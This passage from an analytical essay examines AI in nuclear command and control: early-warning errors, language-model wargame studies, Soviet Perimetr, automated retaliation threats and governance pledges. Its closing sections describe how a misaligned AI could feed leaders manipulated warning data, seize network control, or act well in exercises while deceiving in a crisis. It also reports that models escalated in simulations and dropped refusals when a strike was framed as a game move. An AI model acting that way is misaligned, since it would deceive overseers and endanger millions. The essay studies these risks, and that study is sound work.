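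Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a warning system less sensitive, but then it will miss more attacks. Western discussion usually starts from cases like Petrov's and so focuses on false alarms. Lora Saalman, who also worked on the SIPRI study, argued in *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) that Chinese experts worry more about missing a real attack. Because China has a smaller arsenal and limited early warning, it might lose much of its force to a stealthy or very fast strike before anyone noticed. This fear gives China a reason to bring AI into early warning and to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Outsiders do not know whether China has set its systems that way.

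### Learning from attacks that never happened

Nobody could measure the example's 99% detection rate for a real system, because no country has ever faced a nuclear missile attack. Engineers can record test flights and space launches, but Horowitz points out that they would have to train warning software on simulated attacks. The software may miss an attack that the simulations' designers didn't think of, and it may raise a false alarm if a harmless event resembles a simulated attack.

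Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Software trained on years of peacetime data would classify the movements of bombers, submarines and launchers in a crisis as abnormal, so it might be least reliable when leaders needed it most.

An adversary who hacked the software, or fooled it in the ways the Subversionists feared, could hide a real attack or fake one. Horowitz adds that third parties could try this too. Engineers can estimate how often random faults will occur, but past error rates are little help in predicting interference by an opponent who chooses when to act.

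### Language models as advisers

Since 2024, researchers have used simulated crises to find out what language models would advise a government to do.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4, run invented countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated war between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed.

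In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another.

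Some of the escalation came from the rules of the game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Payne's simulation included random accidents that could only make an action more severe. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of triggering an accident, and 46 accidents occurred. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and a model deliberately chose the third. The critique also objects that aggressive play tended to win.

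Jensen and colleagues used a more controlled design, with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.

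The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked an escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed just 43% of the time. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice.

The language of the question can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them was always the best move. Nine models played it, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the strike as a move in a game.

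Simulations like these can show whether deadlines, wording or language change a model's advice, and they can compare models with each other. They can't show how likely a nuclear war is, because the crises are artificial, nothing is at stake, and developers have since released newer models. None of these studies tested whether an official would follow the advice. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations of American nuclear strategy and says their purpose is exploration, not prediction.

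Accurate advice can still contribute to a terrible decision. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war against Iran. The United States could win the war, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and spare American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6% of people told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

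The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people, now looked like the moderate choice. The experiment involved no AI, and the participants were members of the public, not presidents. It is still relevant to language models, which can easily draft lists of options for leaders, because seeing a list can make people more willing to use nuclear weapons even if every figure in it is correct.

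### Better warning, training and the three stages of trust

Horowitz replies that militaries are unlikely to be so careless. They want systems that work, they test them strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI for critical tasks is already a major obstacle to its use in the American armed forces. Tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes, and software could prevent some of those mistakes.

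More accurate warnings would also help. In the worked example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms in calm times from about 10,000 to 1,000, so officers would face far fewer dangerous moments. But about nine in ten alarms would still be false, and officers would have less practice in recognising false ones. The case for AI is therefore strongest where it adds an independent check on a warning rather than replacing one officers already have.

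Horowitz argues that optimists and pessimists could both be right at different times, because trust in a new technology tends to pass through three stages. At first people expect too much of it. Automation bias is most likely at this stage, and the danger is greatest, as the RAND participants also thought. After disappointments or accidents, people trust the technology too little, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading ones were available. An officer at this stage might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. With enough experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do, which Horowitz calls calibration. He suggests that a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

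Horowitz bases these stages on other technologies, and nuclear warning may not follow them. Calibration depends on experience, but officers experience only false alarms, never real attacks. A major update or a new language model may also fail in ways its predecessor did not, so users would have to learn the new system's limits. Exercises with deliberate software faults could supply some of the missing experience. They would have to teach officers when to accept a machine's advice as well as when to reject it, since the West Point cadets rejected good advice about as often as the public did.

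## Whether a machine could launch the weapons, by a state's choice or against its will

Training officers to judge a machine's advice matters only while officers still make the decision, and a state could choose to hand that decision to a machine. The closest known example is a dead hand, a system that ensures retaliation, with little or no human input, if an attack has destroyed the leadership. The American strategist Herman Kahn had imagined such "doomsday machines" by 1960, though according to Geist and Lohn he meant them as examples of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. Soviet leaders, who feared that the United States might kill them in a first strike, later took the idea seriously.

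### How Perimetr worked

Horowitz and colleagues describe the Soviet Perimetr system from interviews with former Soviet officers. The leadership would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, air pressure and ground tremors would then watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would give launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

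Accounts differ on how much of this the machine did alone. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union studied or built a dead hand but never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that a system was active but did not make clear how automatic it was. Geist and Lohn report that Soviet leaders apparently considered a version that would have fired the surviving missiles by itself, and rejected it for one that always required a person. On most accounts, Perimetr bypassed the normal chain of command but left the last step to a human.

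The Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret, so it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. Former officers explained that it was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. The system also required actual explosions, so a false satellite alarm like the one Petrov faced would not have set it off. The danger was that a real explosion, perhaps an accident, would coincide with a communications failure during a crisis, leaving a few isolated officers to decide whether to start or continue a nuclear war.

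### Which states would accept the risk

Perimetr fits the main prediction that Horowitz and colleagues made in 2019, which is that a state should tolerate more risk from automation if it expects to lose its missiles or its leaders in the first minutes of a war, because it has more to gain. Such a state might automate its early warning, let weapons find their own way to their targets, or make launches more automatic. A state that is confident it could retaliate gains little from automation and still runs the risk of accidents. Horowitz and colleagues add that a regime that fears a coup might automate its forces so that only a few trusted people control them.

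Their main current example is Poseidon, also called Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a very large nuclear warhead across an ocean. Russian television showed a briefing slide about it in November 2015, a leak most Western observers thought was deliberate. Vladimir Putin confirmed the weapon in 2018 and presented it as an answer to American missile defences. Because radio signals travel badly under water, the torpedo has to steer itself for much of its journey.

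It is uncertain how much AI this requires. One Russian report suggested that Poseidon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to follow a simple and fairly direct route, because simple systems are reliable. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. They also doubt that it adds much to Russia's deterrent, since it can reach only ships and coasts. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York, so it could still be travelling after Russia and the United States had agreed to stop fighting.

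American officers have been more cautious about nuclear weapons without crews. In 2016, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said he liked "the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. The Air Force was then planning the B-21 bomber, which it may be able to fly without a pilot. A crewless aircraft on patrol can break down or be captured, as an American stealth drone was in Iran in 2011.

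The contrast supports the prediction, but the two best examples come from the same country, and Horowitz and colleagues knew of both when they formed the theory. China fits the theory less well. Its arsenal has long been more vulnerable than Russia's, yet it has typically kept its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime, which is the opposite of an automatic response. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate may make automation more attractive without being enough to bring it about, because leaders also care about keeping control.

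### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their reasoning as follows. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to a first strike. An attack might destroy the NC3 system before a president could give an order, and an enemy that believed this might be tempted to attack. Automatic retaliation would remove that temptation.

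The critics' first objection is that software fails. Faulty flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of stock-market value in minutes, faster than people could step in. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear strike. An enemy might also hack the system, even if it were disconnected from the internet. The Stuxnet attack damaged an Iranian nuclear facility whose computers were offline. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues found in war games with officers, officials and academics that many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an enemy's nuclear command did so. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many benefits of AI for deterrence, want a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons.

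The United States has also dealt with the problem in other ways. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave lower commanders authority to launch in some circumstances. In 1968 the Air Force introduced a system that could keep transmitting a launch order after the command centres that sent it had been destroyed. A commander might misuse delegated authority, but can at least notice when a warning makes no sense. Lowther and McGiffin's argument is therefore strongest for an attack that would kill everyone with authority but leave weapons intact, and weaker as a general case for replacing people with software.

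### Automation as a way to make threats

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten others into giving way. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite destruction. Thomas Schelling compared confrontations between nuclear powers to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who gave a computer the power to launch would be doing something similar, since the computer would not take the consequences into account unless someone had programmed it to.

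They tested the idea in three preregistered survey experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. The scenario is set in 2030, with Putin still in power and the war in Ukraine over. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. All participants first read a version whose warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In two other versions, Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an intervention. In one of these, humans kept control of the launch, and in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically once warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real.

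The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the British public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. Each person read one of the two nuclear threats. Participants in the first study were told outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study left this out, which made the two threats more alike and the test harder. In October 2024, 117 British members of Parliament read both threats, as worded in the second study.

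Mentioning nuclear weapons made a clear difference, with or without automation. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed its red line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The extra effect of automation was less consistent:

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to give in | Perceived risk of accidental launch |
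|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference | About 9 points higher | No significant difference |

These results fit the theory only partly. If automation works by making a threat more believable, people who give in should also think an attack is more likely. The MPs became more willing to give in, but their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was about the same for both threats, at 38.5% with human control and 39.1% with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or an automated threat may have given them a better excuse for backing down in public.

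The experiments also left out the hardest practical problem, proving that the system exists. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that because automation is in the software, a state cannot show its enemy that it has given up control, unlike a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel where the other driver will see it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept that no state is likely to show an enemy its source code, and that a state might bluff to get the benefit without the danger. But they argue that a threat can work even if the target only half believes it. A claim to have such a system might also be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a leader who is losing a war.

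They still think most leaders are unlikely to automate the use of nuclear weapons, and they advise NATO countries against it. Their evidence shows a possible incentive to automate, but a modest one even when people are told the system is real. It does little to show whether a government would risk an accidental launch to gain that advantage.

### What the promises of human control cover

Several nuclear-armed states have promised not to hand launch decisions to machines. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have similar policies. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

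The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than the American-Chinese statement by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also warns that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond.

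The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but such resolutions do not bind states. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States and Russia had both opposed the text in committee. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime". The American vote is therefore weak evidence that Washington wants to automate launches, but it shows that the government would not accept even a non-binding international rule.

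None of these texts defines human control precisely. Perimetr would arguably have satisfied the American-Chinese statement, because a duty officer in a bunker made the last decision, even though a machine determined when that officer received the power to launch. A leader who switched on an automatic system days before it launched weapons might claim to have exercised control. The texts do not specify how much time a person must have for the decision, or whether that person must be able to check the machine's conclusion against other evidence.

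Arms Control Today's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that attention to the launch decision has obscured AI's effects elsewhere in the command system, where it may give leaders false confidence in what they know. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) reports that its science advisers are similarly concerned that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient. Schwartz and Horowitz would like a legally binding ban on automated launch, which would at least make the consequences of breaking a promise more serious, but they concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

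### Why RAND set takeover aside

Government promises also cannot protect against a system that its operators cannot control. In a takeover, an AI system gains control of weapons or institutions against the will of the people responsible for them. Geist and Lohn considered this possibility in 2018 in discussing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in intelligence, and gave two reasons for leaving it out of their analysis. First, most AI experts did not seem to regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable. Second, if it did arrive, nuclear security would become a minor matter, because a benevolent superintelligence would prevent nuclear war and a hostile one would have many other ways to destroy humanity.

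Geist and Lohn record that participants in the workshops disagreed about whether superintelligence would be safe. The Alarmists expected it to come eventually and probably destroy humanity, whether on purpose or not. The Complacents thought it was unlikely to exist but would probably be safer than people if it did.

The first reason was a report of expert opinion, which could change. The second explains why nuclear strategists might leave the subject to others, but it isn't evidence that a takeover is unlikely. It also leaves out systems that fall well short of superintelligence but could still work against their operators. Geist and Lohn studied AI of intermediate ability, but they assumed that the danger would come from its mistakes or from an enemy tampering with it.

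RAND returned to the question in May 2025 with *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They looked for a scenario in which AI could conclusively kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* why they rejected nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone because there are too many people, spread too widely. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. The team could not rule out extinction by engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases.

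According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted that goal, gained control of key physical systems, persuaded people to help or hid its actions from them, and kept running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

The RAND study is careful but narrow. It does not count a war that killed billions of people as extinction, and the team did not ask whether an AI would try to cause such a war. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a critique on LessWrong, calls the conclusion about nuclear winter "hardly comforting". A commenter replied that RAND had chosen a limited scope and was not trying to comfort anyone about nuclear war. Both points are fair, and together they mean the study cannot settle how much weight nuclear planners should give to AI takeover.

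### Deception without launch authority

Geist and Lohn's first reason has become much weaker since 2018. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger also said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger was publicly supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". These are two specialists' judgements, not a survey of the field, and some people dismissed Hubinger's remarks as marketing. But both specialists know the technology well, and analysts can no longer set the danger aside on the ground that experts consider it remote.

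RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to respond to a "robot insurgency". The participants' priorities included toughening critical infrastructure and preparing a detailed response plan before any crisis.

A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause a nuclear war without launch codes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three routes to nuclear use from the extinction study. A government might deliberately bring AI into its nuclear decisions, an AI might gain unauthorised control through computer networks while safeguards were weak, or an AI might deceive the people who decide. It could spread messages that convince them a strike is necessary, or feed them manipulated technical data. This kind of false warning would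 reach a president through the same channels as an accidental one, and would not break any promise to keep humans in control.

The analysts' best reply is that AI is unlikely to have access to launch controls. Geist and Lohn thought the United States unlikely to give AI direct control of its launchers, and Horowitz and colleagues expected cautious military bureaucracies to be late adopters of machine learning in nuclear operations. The nuclear field's long record of conservatism supports them. But limited access to launch controls does much less to rule out deception, because armed forces are already bringing AI into intelligence and planning. RAND's 2025 finding also refers to "existing constraints", so it holds only while governments keep them in place.

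To take over through nuclear war, an AI would have to survive without people. The war would also wreck the power supplies and data centres on which AI depends, so a system that needed them would have reason to avoid starting it. This makes a deliberate all-out war a less likely means of takeover, but an AI could still threaten war, or cause one by miscalculating while trying to manipulate one government against another.

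Analysts can also reply that the same precautions help whatever the cause of a false warning. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons and investing in AI safety research, even for people who doubt the risk of extinction. Independent sensors and time to check them would protect leaders from faulty software and hackers. They would give less protection from a deceptive system, which might behave well in every exercise and deceive its users only in a real crisis. If copies of one model both analysed the warning data and advised the president, their agreement would prove as little as agreement between two sensors running the same software.
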